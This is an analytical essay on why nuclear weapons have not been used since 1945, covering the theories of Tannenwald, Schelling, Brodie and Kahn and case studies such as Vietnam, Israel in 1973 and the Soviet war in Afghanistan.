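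President Lyndon Johnson gave the best-known statement of the idea in Detroit on 7 September 1964. He was running for election against Barry Goldwater, a senator who wanted to give commanders more freedom to use tactical nuclear weapons. Johnson said there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon". He said that for "19 peril-filled years" no nation had used nuclear weapons against another, and that to do so now would be a political decision of the highest order. Schelling took him to mean that the United States had built up an investment in non-use over those years, which a single nuclear attack would destroy.

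Johnson had an obvious motive to make Goldwater look dangerous, so his speech is poor evidence of what he would have done in a losing war. It is better evidence about the public, because a presidential candidate expected voters to accept the record of non-use as a reason for continuing it, only eleven years after NSC 162/2 had described nuclear weapons as no less available than other munitions.

Repetition cannot explain how the record began, though. A long run of abstention may also mean only that no tempting occasion arose.

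### Rival explanations

T. V. Paul agrees that abstention has become an obligation, but the leaders in his account are more self-interested. Even a leader who would feel no guilt about a nuclear attack on a state without nuclear weapons has reasons to refrain, because the attacker would look cruel and reckless and would set a precedent that might encourage other states to acquire or use nuclear weapons. Like Paul, the political scientist Scott Sagan prefers to call non-use a tradition rather than a taboo, and he bases it on prudence and worry about precedents.

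Tannenwald replies that officials talked about a taboo, with a sense of obligation, and not only about prudence. This is a weaker answer to Paul than it seems, because Eisenhower and Dulles talked about a taboo that other people held and that they themselves wanted to remove, as one would expect from Paul's account. But the leaders in Paul's account fear for their reputations only because an audience already disapproves of nuclear weapons, and something had to create that disapproval. The protests and the arguments at the United Nations help to explain it, so the two accounts are partly complementary.

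Deterrence is the most familiar explanation for non-use, but in a 1999 article Tannenwald called it "either wrong or incomplete". It does little to explain non-use in wars against states that could not retaliate and had no nuclear ally. She adds that the superpowers reached a strategic stalemate only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had appeared. Her argument about timing is weaker, because a government can fear retaliation long before it faces annihilation. Eisenhower was already worried about a Soviet attack on Japan's cities in 1953.

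The simplest explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons in the Korean War is that commanders had no military need for them. That fits the fighting inside Korea but not the Joint Chiefs' plans for attacking China.

Scholars usually sort such explanations into "rationalist" and "normative" ones. Goddard and Larkin argue that this division hides distinct mechanisms on both sides, such as the cost of a nuclear war and the credibility of the threat to fight one. Eisenhower's threat of massive retaliation carried an enormous cost, but critics doubted that the United States would risk its own destruction over a limited attack. Strategists who think deterrence depends on cost can be satisfied with a modest force that would survive an attack, while those who think it depends on credibility will want a wider range of options, including smaller weapons.

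Goddard and Larkin also complain that researchers neglect how people argue over norms. When the US Navy and Air Force fought before Congress over nuclear strategy in 1949, they appealed to rival principles, the protection of civilians and the right to retaliate in self-defence. Fear for one's reputation is hard to class as either rationalist or normative, because it may be entirely selfish but depends on other people seeing a bright line at nuclear use.

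### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations differ over the reasons leaders would give in private, and over the change in circumstances that would free them to act.

| Explanation | Likely private reason | What would weaken restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Using the weapon is wrong, or nobody raises it | A change in beliefs about the weapon |
| Civilian protection | Too many civilians would die | A remote target or a more accurate weapon |
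| Reputation and precedent | Others would condemn or copy us | A sympathetic audience |
| Deterrence by cost | Retaliation would be ruinous | Smaller weapons or better defences |
| Deterrence by credibility | The enemy really would retaliate | Doubts about the enemy's resolve |
| Lack of military need | Conventional weapons will do | A target that only a nuclear weapon can destroy |

The most useful historical case would be a war in which a nuclear attack promised a clear military gain, few civilian deaths and no retaliation. Later wars come close in some respects. Even then, records that don't mention a nuclear option are ambiguous, because officials may leave out an option they consider unthinkable or one they consider useless.

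The debate over the neutron bomb provides further evidence. The United States developed this weapon in the late 1970s, and it produces more radiation and less blast than other nuclear weapons of its size. Tannenwald notes that it met the traditional requirements of just-war theory, yet protesters feared that it would blur the line between conventional and nuclear war, and President Carter shelved it. Concern for civilians alone would not have led him to do so, but fear of escalation might have, since a weapon that seems easier to use could start a larger nuclear war.

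Goddard and Larkin recommend experiments that vary the severity of retaliation separately from its probability. They also suggest having officials play war games and explain their choices, because the public may reason differently from people trained in nuclear strategy. They warn that surveys describing nuclear weapons as "precise" could make participants more willing to accept the weapons.

### From belief to law

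From 1961, the non-aligned countries used their new majority in the UN General Assembly to pass resolutions that called for a ban on using nuclear weapons and equated their use with crimes against humanity. The resolutions were not binding, and the United States consistently voted against them. In 1994 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

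In their advisory opinion of 8 July 1996, the judges found no rule that banned nuclear weapons completely. One passage called nuclear use generally unlawful but left open the case of a state fighting for survival. The judges split seven to seven on that passage, and it passed on the casting vote of the court's president. Tannenwald points out that an attack on warships at sea or on troops in an isolated place might also be lawful.

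The court also considered whether repeated non-use had created a legal duty not to use nuclear weapons. Some states argued that fifty years of non-use reflected such a duty. Others replied that the weapons had gone unused because circumstances justifying their use had not arisen. The judges found governments too deeply divided on this to infer a duty from the record. Non-use had not become customary law by 1996, although many people already regarded it as a moral obligation.

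Supporters of a ban then sought a treaty. After three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017. The Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. The treaty has no exception for a state fighting for survival, so it settles the question the court left open, but only for its parties. According to nuclear-news, 26 states have signed the treaty but not yet ratified it.

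The treaty's first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Its president, Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, said it defied credibility that states could keep nuclear weapons forever and never use them. Delegates adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. In the declaration, they condemned "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

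All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, as did the NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). Japan, the only country to have suffered nuclear attack, declined even to send observers. News On Japan's *Japan Declines to Attend Nuclear Disarmament Conference as Observer* reports that its foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, stressed that a world without nuclear weapons required the involvement of the states that have them.

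The United States, Britain and France announced on the day the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was adopted that they did not intend ever to join. They called it incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. In October 2018 they issued a statement with Russia and China denying that the treaty bound them or contributed to customary law. That denial has legal weight because a state that objects persistently while a custom is forming can usually avoid being bound by it. The treaty's supporters therefore depend mainly on public pressure like the pressure that frustrated Eisenhower and Dulles. Governments that do not answer to voters have less reason to give way to it.

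## Why does the line separate nuclear from conventional weapons when their power overlaps?

The United Nations definition of 1948 put every atomic weapon in the same class, however small its explosion. This caused little difficulty while all atomic bombs were far more powerful than conventional ones. But Schelling noted in his 2005 lecture that by the end of Eisenhower's presidency, designers could make nuclear weapons with lower yields than the largest conventional explosives. A limit on destructive power would no longer have separated the two kinds of weapon.

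### Where the yields overlap

The Davy Crockett was the smallest nuclear weapon the United States deployed. Soldiers fired it from a light gun with a range of up to two and a half miles, and the army kept it from 1961 to 1971 for use against Soviet troops in Europe. According to Brookings' *The Davy Crockett*, its W54 warhead weighed 51 pounds and could be set as low as 10 tons of TNT. Two warheads from the stockpile, tested in Nevada in July 1962, yielded 22 and 18 tons.

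The American MOAB, a conventional bomb first used in combat in Afghanistan in 2017, yields 11 tons of TNT, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is a MOAB, a.k.a. the Mother of All Bombs?* Russia has a larger conventional bomb that yields about 88,000 pounds of TNT, or 40 tons, according to The National Interest's *There Is No Hiding From The Air Force's GBU-43*. That is four times the yield of the W54 nuclear warhead at its lowest setting.

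For single bombs, the overlap is narrow. The B61's lowest setting, 300 tons, is more than seven times the yield of the Russian bomb. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15,000 tons, according to doc.surf's *Nuclear weapons of the United States*. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile* lists both a missile warhead of 9 million tons and a portable mine with the W54's 10 tons in the American arsenal of 1983. The word "nuclear" therefore covered weapons whose yields differed by a factor of 900,000.

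These figures exaggerate the differences in blast damage. The energy of an explosion spreads through a volume, and volume grows as the cube of the radius. The distance at which the blast has a given strength therefore grows only as the cube root of the yield:

radius₁ / radius₂ = (yield₁ / yield₂)^(1/3)

The Hiroshima bomb had about 1,364 times the yield of a MOAB (15,000 tons of TNT divided by 11). Blast radius grows with the cube root of yield, so the Hiroshima blast reached about 11 times as far and covered about 120 times the area.

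| Weapon | Yield (tons of TNT) | Blast radius, MOAB = 1 | Blast area, MOAB = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W54, lowest setting | 10 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| MOAB (conventional) | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| W54, larger 1962 test | 22 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Largest Russian conventional bomb | 40 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| B61, lowest setting | 300 | 3 | 9 |
| Hiroshima bomb | 15,000 | 11 | 120 |
| Largest American warhead, 1983 | 9,000,000 | 94 | 8,700 |

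Many small explosions therefore do more blast damage than one large explosion with the same total energy. If 1,364 MOABs fell far enough apart, they would devastate about 11 times the area that the Hiroshima bomb did. This helps explain how conventional air forces could match an atomic bomb. The fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed at least as many people as died immediately at Hiroshima, although the cube-root rule does not describe damage by fire.

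### What still differs at equal yield

A nuclear explosion gives off neutrons and gamma rays within the first minute. At very low yields this radiation kills people well beyond the range of serious blast damage, so a W54 set to 10 tons would have been deadlier to troops in the open than a MOAB. It would also have left radioactive material behind, while Popular Science's *The Pentagon just dropped the ‘mother of all bombs’* points out that the MOAB has no such after-effects. But fallout increases with the amount of material that fissions, and an explosion of a few tons produces very little compared with the Hiroshima bomb.

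The more important difference is how much destruction an army can carry. A MOAB weighs more than 400 times as much as a W54, and the Air Force drops it from the ramp of a cargo plane. The Tokyo raid required nearly 300 bombers, while a single aircraft dropped the Hiroshima bomb. Tannenwald therefore calls nuclear weapons uniquely destructive "per pound or per weapon", but not necessarily in aggregate. A government with a few nuclear weapons left can still destroy several cities after it has run out of the conventional bombers it would need to repeat the Tokyo raid.

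These differences justify some caution even about small nuclear weapons, but they do not explain why the line should fall exactly at zero. A government could reasonably consider a 10-ton nuclear shell fired at ships far out at sea less harmful than a fire raid on a city.

### Limits that nobody negotiates

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) conceded that the technical characteristics of nuclear weapons no longer gave much reason to treat them as special, since they had become small enough for ground troops and for combat between aircraft. Some planners concluded that a small, accurate nuclear weapon was just another form of artillery. Schelling replied that they had analysed what weapons do but also needed to analyse how enemies come to limit a war.

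Schelling imagined two enemies at war who both want to keep the war from growing. They cannot easily agree on rules, so each must guess what the other will tolerate, knowing that the other is guessing too. He compared them to two people who have to divide $100 without communicating. They can succeed by choosing an equal split, because each expects the other to find it obvious. An outcome that people converge on for this reason is called a focal point.

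Enemies sometimes negotiate while they fight, as the Americans and Chinese did for two years during the Korean War. Schelling thought focal points matter in talks too, because each side suspects the other would concede a little more rather than fail to agree. A negotiator who lowers his demand from 60 per cent to 50 can plausibly refuse to go further, but if he goes down to 49, the other side will expect him to keep conceding.

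Governments can also agree on limits before a war begins. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling observed that many countries in the Second World War kept to detailed conventions on prisoners and hospitals. Enemies could hardly have invented those rules during the fighting. Limits have to be obvious mainly when the two sides have no written agreement to rely on. Nuclear-armed states had no such agreement on using nuclear weapons in war in 1960, and they still don't, because none of them accepts a treaty that bans their use.

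### Differences of kind and differences of degree

Schelling argued that people recognise a difference of kind more easily than a difference of degree. When a retreating army reaches a river, both sides expect it to make a stand there. If it gives up the river, neither side can predict where it will stop.

Nuclear yields, ranges and targets vary almost continuously. A government can propose a limit of one kiloton or five, but it has no good reason to expect the enemy to think of the same number. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling asked, "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" The growing variety of nuclear weapons persuaded planners to treat small ones as ordinary, but Schelling saw it as another reason not to, because it made this problem worse.

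Limits on explosive power can work when governments negotiate them and have time to measure compliance. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons. American officials then spent years accusing the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, while scientists argued over how to estimate yields from seismic readings. Commanders in a war would have only hours to settle a similar dispute.

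Schelling gave the Yalu river, which separates North Korea from China, as one example of a difference of kind. He argued that entering China "a little bit" would not have been a small step, because there was no obvious place to stop beyond the border. In his account, American aircraft never bombed air bases in China during the Korean War, and Chinese aircraft on bombing missions touched down in North Korea on the way so that their raids would officially start there.

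Neither side kept to these limits as neatly as Schelling suggests. American fighter pilots sometimes chased enemy aircraft across the Yalu, and Soviet pilots secretly fought them in aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. Both governments kept quiet about the Soviet pilots, and the war stayed in Korea. So a sharp line can survive some violations if both sides choose to ignore them. A nuclear explosion on a battlefield would be much harder to ignore. Even a very small one would leave radioactive traces, and the side that suffered it would usually have good reason to publicise it.

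### Does "none" have a rival?

Schelling proposed a test in which several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize only if they all write the same one. The limit can be simple, or it can specify sizes, targets, warnings or who is allowed to use the weapons. He predicted that anyone who wrote an elaborate rule would match few of the others, or none.

Schelling's historical example was poison gas, which he said was not used in the Second World War. A rule of "no gas" needed no explanation, while "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. The two sides could have allowed gas only against soldiers, or only in defence, and a rule like that might have been fairer to one of them. All the European participants had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925 against chemical weapons, but Schelling thought it mattered mainly as a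 rule that each side could keep as long as the other did. In the 2005 lecture he added that Eisenhower, as Allied commander in Europe, had apparently never suggested using gas "just exactly as you would use a bullet", the phrase Eisenhower later applied to nuclear weapons.

Schelling's example of poison gas is less clear-cut than he made it. Japan used gas against Chinese troops, who could not reply in kind. Germany and Britain, which both had large stocks, did not use it against each other in battle. This suggests that fear of retaliation accounted for much of the restraint, and that the simple rule of "no gas" gave the two sides a clear limit but not the motive to observe it. Fear of retaliation explains less of the nuclear record, since nuclear-armed states have also held back against enemies that could not retaliate.

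The prize test has a weakness too. Schelling let participants write "no limits at all", which is just as simple as "no nuclear weapons". To rule it out, he had to assume that both sides want some limit, and a government close to defeat may not. There are also other simple limits, such as "not on the enemy's homeland" or "only at sea". "No nuclear weapons" is probably the most obvious limit, but it may not be the only one that enemies could recognise.

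### Why one exception might matter so much

If each side keeps to the line because it expects the other to, a single nuclear attack weakens the line by changing that expectation. Schelling warned in *The Strategy of Conflict* that the main inhibition on using nuclear weapons might disappear with the first use. The United States could not use them for convenience in one war and then count on everybody to abstain in the next.

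American leaders had considered using nuclear weapons to defend Quemoy, an island off the Chinese coast. He thought that if they ever did so, they should care less about the island than about the precedent they were setting. The Chinese or Russians would also be thinking about the precedent, and might reply with nuclear weapons even if that did nothing to help an invasion, because they would not want to accept an inferior position in later wars. He compared this to a boy pulling a switchblade on his teacher, which makes the knife the issue regardless of what they were arguing about before.

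In 1960 Schelling did not claim that the distinction was desirable. He said a government wanting more freedom to use nuclear weapons should first try to erode the distinction. It might use "nuclear dynamite" for large earth-moving projects in poor countries, or train friendly troops there with real nuclear explosions. A government that wanted to strengthen the distinction could negotiate over a suspension of tests. By 2005 he supported the distinction, calling the convention "an asset to be treasured".

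His idea about dynamite was close to real proposals. Engineers suggested using peaceful nuclear explosions to dig harbours, cut new river beds in northern Russia and divert the waters of the Nile. In Schelling's account, the decisive objection was that such projects would get the world used to nuclear explosions. He also remembered a 1970s proposal to set off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns and generate electricity from the steam. Its supporters presented it as clean energy, but American arms controllers and energy analysts unanimously dismissed it without argument. Critics of the neutron bomb made a similar case against blurring the line.

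These fears turned out to be exaggerated. The Soviet Union carried out more than 100 peaceful nuclear explosions, some of them to create reservoirs or put out fires at gas wells, and the United States carried out 27. Governments also tested some 2,000 nuclear devices. None of these explosions led to the use of nuclear weapons in war. People evidently distinguish between exploding a nuclear device and attacking someone with it, so the line can hold despite exceptions outside war.

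Nobody knows whether the line would hold after an exception in war. Gas gives some reason for hope, because armies used it heavily in the First World War and most abstained in the Second. Schelling became less certain over time. In 1960 he wrote that a nuclear attack would substantially discredit the limit "for all time". In the 2005 lecture he asked whether the tradition could have recovered if Truman had used nuclear weapons in Korea, and answered that we do not know. The horror might have strengthened the inhibition, or the weapons might have come to look effective and even merciful. He thought much would have depended on how carefully the attacker confined them to military targets.

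### Did people find the line or make it?

Tannenwald objects that focal points are not natural but depend on culture, politics and who the parties are. In her view, people had to create the distinction between nuclear and other weapons, and then maintain it as designers produced smaller nuclear weapons.

The early history supports her. Nuclear weapons were as different in kind in August 1945 as they are now, but they carried little stigma then. People usually become less impressed by a new weapon as they get used to it, but Reinhardt (1964), in *Nuclear Weapons and Limited Warfare*, observed that Hiroshima's impact on people's minds had grown with time. Physics cannot explain that change, because the physical difference between the smallest nuclear weapons and the largest conventional bombs was shrinking over the same years.

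Simplicity is not enough to make a limit hold. "Do not bomb cities" is a simple rule about kind, not degree, and many governments endorsed something like it before 1939, but it collapsed during the war. Tannenwald writes that two moral views of nuclear weapons competed after 1945. The traditional military view was that a weapon is neutral and everything depends on how it is used, while the other view was that the weapon itself is forbidden. Schelling's argument helps explain why the second view was easier to agree on and defend. It does not explain why so many people wanted to forbid this weapon in particular, which requires looking at the fallout, the protests and the diplomacy.

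Schelling would have accepted much of this. He wrote in 1960 that nuclear weapons are different because of "a powerful tradition that they are different", and that a limit gets its authority from people's expectations, not from the river or weapon that marks it. His advice on how to erode the distinction makes sense only if people can unmake it. The two accounts differ mainly in what they leave out. Schelling says little about where the tradition came from, and Tannenwald's moral argument does not by itself rule out using a small weapon far from civilians.

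### Brodie's attack on the firebreak theory

Bernard Brodie accepted that the world distinguished nuclear weapons from all others, but in 1965 he attacked a strategy that relied on this distinction to keep wars limited. He wrote that its keenest supporters seemed to assume that both sides would keep raising the level of conventional violence until they reached the nuclear line, then stop, about equally grateful that it was there. They also seemed to assume that the line would hold better after heavy fighting than after a skirmish. Brodie admitted that they would not put it this way themselves.

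Brodie had good reason to suspect the reverse of that last assumption. A government that has lost an army has more cause to use nuclear weapons than one that has lost a border post. He also complained that the theory relied on a mechanical barrier when the outcome would depend on what the enemy wanted and feared. Supporters rejected a limit on the size of nuclear weapons because the enemy might misjudge the size of an explosion, or pretend to misjudge it, and reply with a bigger weapon. Brodie pointed out that this matters only if the enemy wants to use a bigger weapon.

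Brodie also argued that limited nuclear use, or the threat of it, was at least as likely to check a war as to expand it. An aggressor testing his opponent expects to gain something at little risk. If the defender responds with a small nuclear attack, the aggressor learns that the defender will accept more danger than he had thought. He retreats because he also fears general war and may be even worse off at the next level of violence. Brodie said this depended on reading the enemy's intentions correctly. The Soviet Union might back down if it was only probing the Western position in Berlin, but it would behave differently if it believed it was fighting for its life.

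His evidence came from confrontations in which the Soviet Union had been cautious. In October 1963, for example, Soviet guards on the road to Berlin withheld permission for an American convoy to proceed. In such incidents the guards sometimes uncovered their guns when the American commander announced that he would proceed anyway, but the Soviet commander then waved the convoy through. This is good evidence that Soviet leaders did not want to fight the United States, but little evidence of what they would have done after a nuclear weapon had killed Soviet soldiers, when retreat would have been far more humiliating.

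Brodie's argument also relied on American nuclear superiority, which he expected to matter more as a conflict escalated. The Soviet Union reached rough nuclear parity within about a decade. When neither side is superior, each can hope that a small nuclear attack will make the other retreat, and both may be wrong.

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling noticed a further danger. If everyone believes that the first nuclear explosion makes rapid escalation likely, they will hesitate to cause it. But once it has happened, they will expect escalation and may act in ways that bring it about. The belief that discourages first use could therefore make first use more dangerous if it happens. Brodie, however, thought that abhorrence of nuclear weapons would make people slower to fire them even in reply. Both effects are plausible, and there has been no case that could show which is stronger.

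Brodie had a stronger argument when he said that the line needs the enemy's cooperation. He suggested that China's decision to enter the Korean War might have been influenced by the five months its leaders had spent watching the Americans fight, sometimes desperately, without nuclear weapons. In 1965 Soviet theorists still appeared to reject the idea of a firebreak. Yet during that decade, as Schelling pointed out in 2005, the Soviet Union spent heavily on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs in Europe. This capability would have been useless in a war that was bound to turn nuclear. The Soviet government had apparently begun the cooperation that Brodie doubted, even while denying it.

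### Further firebreaks inside nuclear war

Herman Kahn, a co-founder of the Hudson Institute, gave the most detailed account of the limits that might remain after the first nuclear attack. In *On Escalation* (1965), he arranged crises and wars on a ladder of 44 rungs, from a minor crisis to a "spasm" in which both sides fire everything they have. He placed thresholds between groups of rungs. One is the first deliberate use of nuclear weapons, and the three above it are attacks on the superpowers' homelands, general war between them, and attacks on cities.

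Kahn also put a rung called "barely nuclear war" below the threshold of nuclear use. It covers an accidental or unauthorised explosion, and even a deliberate one that the attacker passes off as an accident. On this view the line can survive a nuclear explosion if both sides find it convenient to treat the explosion as a mistake, much as both sides ignored the Soviet pilots in Korea.

If Kahn was right, "none" is not the only possible limit on nuclear use, since borders and cities also meet Schelling's standard of differing in kind from what surrounds them. Schelling accepted this. A 1966 survey of the debate, published by the U.S. Naval Institute, groups him with Kahn among those who refused to rule out a limited nuclear war. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he wanted any American use of nuclear weapons to look like a step within a limited war rather than a rejection of all limits. The idea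 still has supporters. The Heritage Foundation's *Defining Limited Nuclear War* (2025) argues that such a war is "not improbable", and opens with Schelling's warning against confusing the unfamiliar with the improbable.

Kahn nevertheless thought the line between conventional and nuclear war was exceptionally sharp. In a passage published in 1984, after his death, he called the firebreaks there "very large and very clear". Watts quoted those words at the start of *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks* (2013), a report from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments. The higher thresholds are harder to see in practice. Many airfields and command posts are close to cities, so an attack that one side intends as purely military may look to the other like the destruction of a city. A threshold at the superpowers' borders also does not protect everyone. According to Brodie, the French prime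 minister Georges Pompidou objected that a war with tactical nuclear weapons would make Europe the scorched battleground and leave the United States untouched.

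## Why have nuclear-armed states accepted defeat or stalemate without using nuclear weapons?

Two enemies could both stop at the sharp line between conventional and nuclear weapons, but a government that is losing a war may not want to stop there. Since 1945 nuclear-armed states have lost several wars and become stuck in others, mostly against opponents without nuclear weapons. The most useful cases are the United States in Vietnam, Israel in October 1973, the Soviet Union in Afghanistan and Russia in Ukraine. Four things matter in each: whether there was a useful target, whether the opponent or its allies could retaliate, what political damage nuclear use would have done, and whether leaders saw it as an option at all.

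### Vietnam: the search for a target

In the spring of 1966 the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior Pentagon official suggest that it might be a good idea to "toss in a nuke from time to time". The remark appalled Dyson and three other members of JASON, a group of scientists who advised the Pentagon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*. They decided to work out what nuclear weapons could do in Vietnam. In their secret study, *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967), they considered only military targets and tried to keep out of political and moral argument.

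Their main finding was that American forces had trouble locating enemy troops, not killing them. In one army exercise, a reconnaissance plane's crew flew eight sorties over infantry, artillery and tanks without spotting a target. Small units moving under forest cover would be even harder to find. Nuclear weapons could block jungle trails by knocking down trees, but the scientists guessed that 50,000 men could reopen many of the trails in a month or two, and "a tree can only be blown down once". Replacing the existing bombing campaign against North Vietnam with a nuclear one would have taken about 3,000 weapons a year, roughly a tenth of the American stockpile at the time.

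The scientists disliked the idea from the start, so they had a motive to find that it would not work. But they conceded that airfields were ideal targets and that nuclear weapons could quickly have put North Vietnam's ten working airfields out of action. They also thought nuclear weapons would defeat a Chinese army that invaded in large formations.

Dyson and colleagues worried more about retaliation. North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union could supply some, and American forces were crowded into 14 bases. About 100 weapons of 10 kilotons each, fired from just outside the bases, would have essentially destroyed the American ability to fight in Vietnam. Dyson and colleagues also called the likely political effects "uniformly bad" and thought Japan might abrogate its treaty obligations. They expected guerrillas elsewhere to seek nuclear weapons.

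### Vietnam: Johnson and Nixon

In January 1968 North Vietnamese troops surrounded the American base at Khe Sanh, and President Johnson feared another Dien Bien Phu. *How Close Did the United States Actually Get to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Milonopoulos, 2018) uses Johnson's papers to reconstruct what happened next. On 1 February General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked commanders whether the area had suitable nuclear targets. Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the Pacific commander, replied that a group in Okinawa was already planning for nuclear use there under the codename Fracture Jaw.

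Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, warned Johnson the next day that the generals might ask for nuclear weapons, but did not mention the plan. Johnson telephoned Wheeler that evening, but the planning continued, and by 7 February Sharp thought the plan was detailed enough to carry out. Then Senator Eugene McCarthy, who was challenging Johnson for the Democratic nomination, said publicly that he knew of demands for nuclear weapons. Johnson was furious and had the planning shut down. On 12 February Sharp ordered General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, to stop work and conceal that the plan had existed.

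Khe Sanh came closer than most battles in Vietnam to offering a useful nuclear target. The enemy had massed around the base, and Westmoreland wrote in his memoirs that few civilians lived nearby. He had told Wheeler that nuclear or chemical weapons would be "active candidates" if the situation changed dramatically. Johnson did not want anyone even to ask him for permission to use nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that he found the option repugnant or politically ruinous, though it doesn't show which. The garrison held out with the help of heavy conventional bombing, so he never had to refuse a desperate request.

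Richard Nixon was more willing to consider using nuclear weapons. In 1969 he and his adviser Henry Kissinger hoped to frighten North Vietnam into concessions, and Kissinger's staff planned a bombing and mining campaign called Duck Hook. A planning paper from that September included a "clean nuclear interdiction" of three mountain passes into Laos and nuclear attacks on two railways to China, as Burr and Kimball (2015) report in *Nixon Wanted the "Other Side" to Think He and Kissinger*. "Clean" probably meant a small airburst that would produce little fallout.

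Nixon cancelled Duck Hook in early October and instead ordered a secret worldwide nuclear alert, which changed neither Hanoi's position nor Moscow's. *Nixon White House Considered Nuclear Options Against North Vietnam, Declassified Documents Reveal* (Burr and Kimball, 2006) lists his reasons for cancelling, which included opposition from the secretaries of defence and state, the coming antiwar protests and doubts about public support. Those reasons applied to the whole campaign, most of which was conventional, so they explain little about nuclear weapons in particular.

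Nixon returned to the idea in April 1972, when he told Kissinger he was interested in using "a nuclear bomb" instead of destroying North Vietnam's dikes. He assumed that the bomb would kill fewer civilians, so concern for civilians was briefly an argument in favour of a nuclear attack. Kissinger and other advisers had misgivings, and Nixon dropped the idea. American troops left in 1973, and Congress then prohibited further American fighting in Indochina, so when North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975, President Ford could not legally have sent even conventional bombers.

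### Israel in October 1973

Israel already had nuclear weapons when Egypt and Syria attacked its forces on 6 October 1973 in the Sinai and the Golan Heights, which it had captured in 1967. Within a day Syrian tanks were advancing through the Golan, and Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, feared for the country's existence.

The best account of Dayan's proposal comes from Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to the minister Yisrael Galili, in Cohen (2008), *Interview with Arnan 'Sini' Azaryahu by Avner Cohen*. As a meeting with Prime Minister Golda Meir was breaking up on 7 October, Dayan suggested preparing a nuclear demonstration, so that Israel could carry one out within minutes if the government decided to. He had already brought the head of the atomic energy commission, who was waiting in the corridor. Galili and the deputy prime minister, Yigal Allon, objected strongly, saying that reserves were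 on their way and that Israel could hold. Meir told Dayan to forget it, and Galili went back to make sure that she told the waiting official the same thing herself.

Azaryahu, who was not in the room, heard the story from Galili, one of Dayan's opponents, and told it to Cohen 35 years later. Colby, Cohen and colleagues (2013), in *The Israeli “Nuclear Alert” of 1973*, still judge it likely that Dayan made the proposal and that Meir's ministers rejected it. They also think Israel probably took some precautionary steps with its nuclear forces, without meaning to signal to anyone. INSS's *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair* disputes the more dramatic story that Israel armed its missiles with nuclear warheads.

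A demonstration did not need a military target, so a shortage of targets could not have ruled it out. Egypt and Syria could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union supported both. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), the United States put its nuclear forces on worldwide alert later in the war, when it feared that Soviet troops would intervene, and the Soviet Union reportedly issued a preliminary alert order in response. A nuclear explosion would also have endangered Israel's relations with the United States, on which it depended for arms.

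Allon and Galili believed that the weapons existed only to deter. Dayan thought Israel might need them on the battlefield in an extreme emergency. The other leaders rejected that option while they still expected to win by conventional means, and Israel did soon push the Syrians back. President Sadat of Egypt had also wanted only a limited war that would force Israel and the United States to negotiate. Nobody knows what Meir would have decided if the reserves had failed and Syrian tanks had reached Israeli towns.

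### The Soviet Union in Afghanistan

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 and withdrew its last troops in February 1989, after losing about 15,000 soldiers. The mujahideen rebels fought in small bands in the mountains and had even fewer targets suitable for nuclear weapons than the Viet Cong. Their camps in Pakistan were easier to find, but an attack on a partner of the United States would have been far more dangerous than one inside Afghanistan.

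If the Soviet Union had used nuclear weapons in Afghanistan, it probably would not have faced nuclear retaliation, because the mujahideen had no nuclear weapons and the United States was unlikely to risk its own cities to avenge them. But a nuclear attack would have done it serious political damage. The UN General Assembly had already condemned the Soviet invasion by 104 votes to 18, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted arms agreements with Washington.

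Historians have found no record that Soviet leaders considered using nuclear weapons in Afghanistan. The leaders may have seen it as unthinkable or merely pointless. Soviet forces bombed villages, destroyed crops and scattered mines over large areas, so the lack of any record does not reflect concern for Afghan civilians.

### Four shorter cases

China invaded Vietnam in February 1979 to punish it for overthrowing the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. Its army suffered heavy losses and left after about a month. A nuclear attack might have brought retaliation from the Soviet Union, which had a treaty with Vietnam. China could also declare success and withdraw, because its stated aim was only to teach Vietnam a lesson.

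Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons. Some of the British ships that sailed to retake the islands carried nuclear depth charges because the navy had not had time to unload them. The government had these weapons brought home unused. The war is evidence that nuclear weapons do not deter every attack, but it is weaker evidence that Britain would have accepted defeat without using them, because Britain won with conventional forces.

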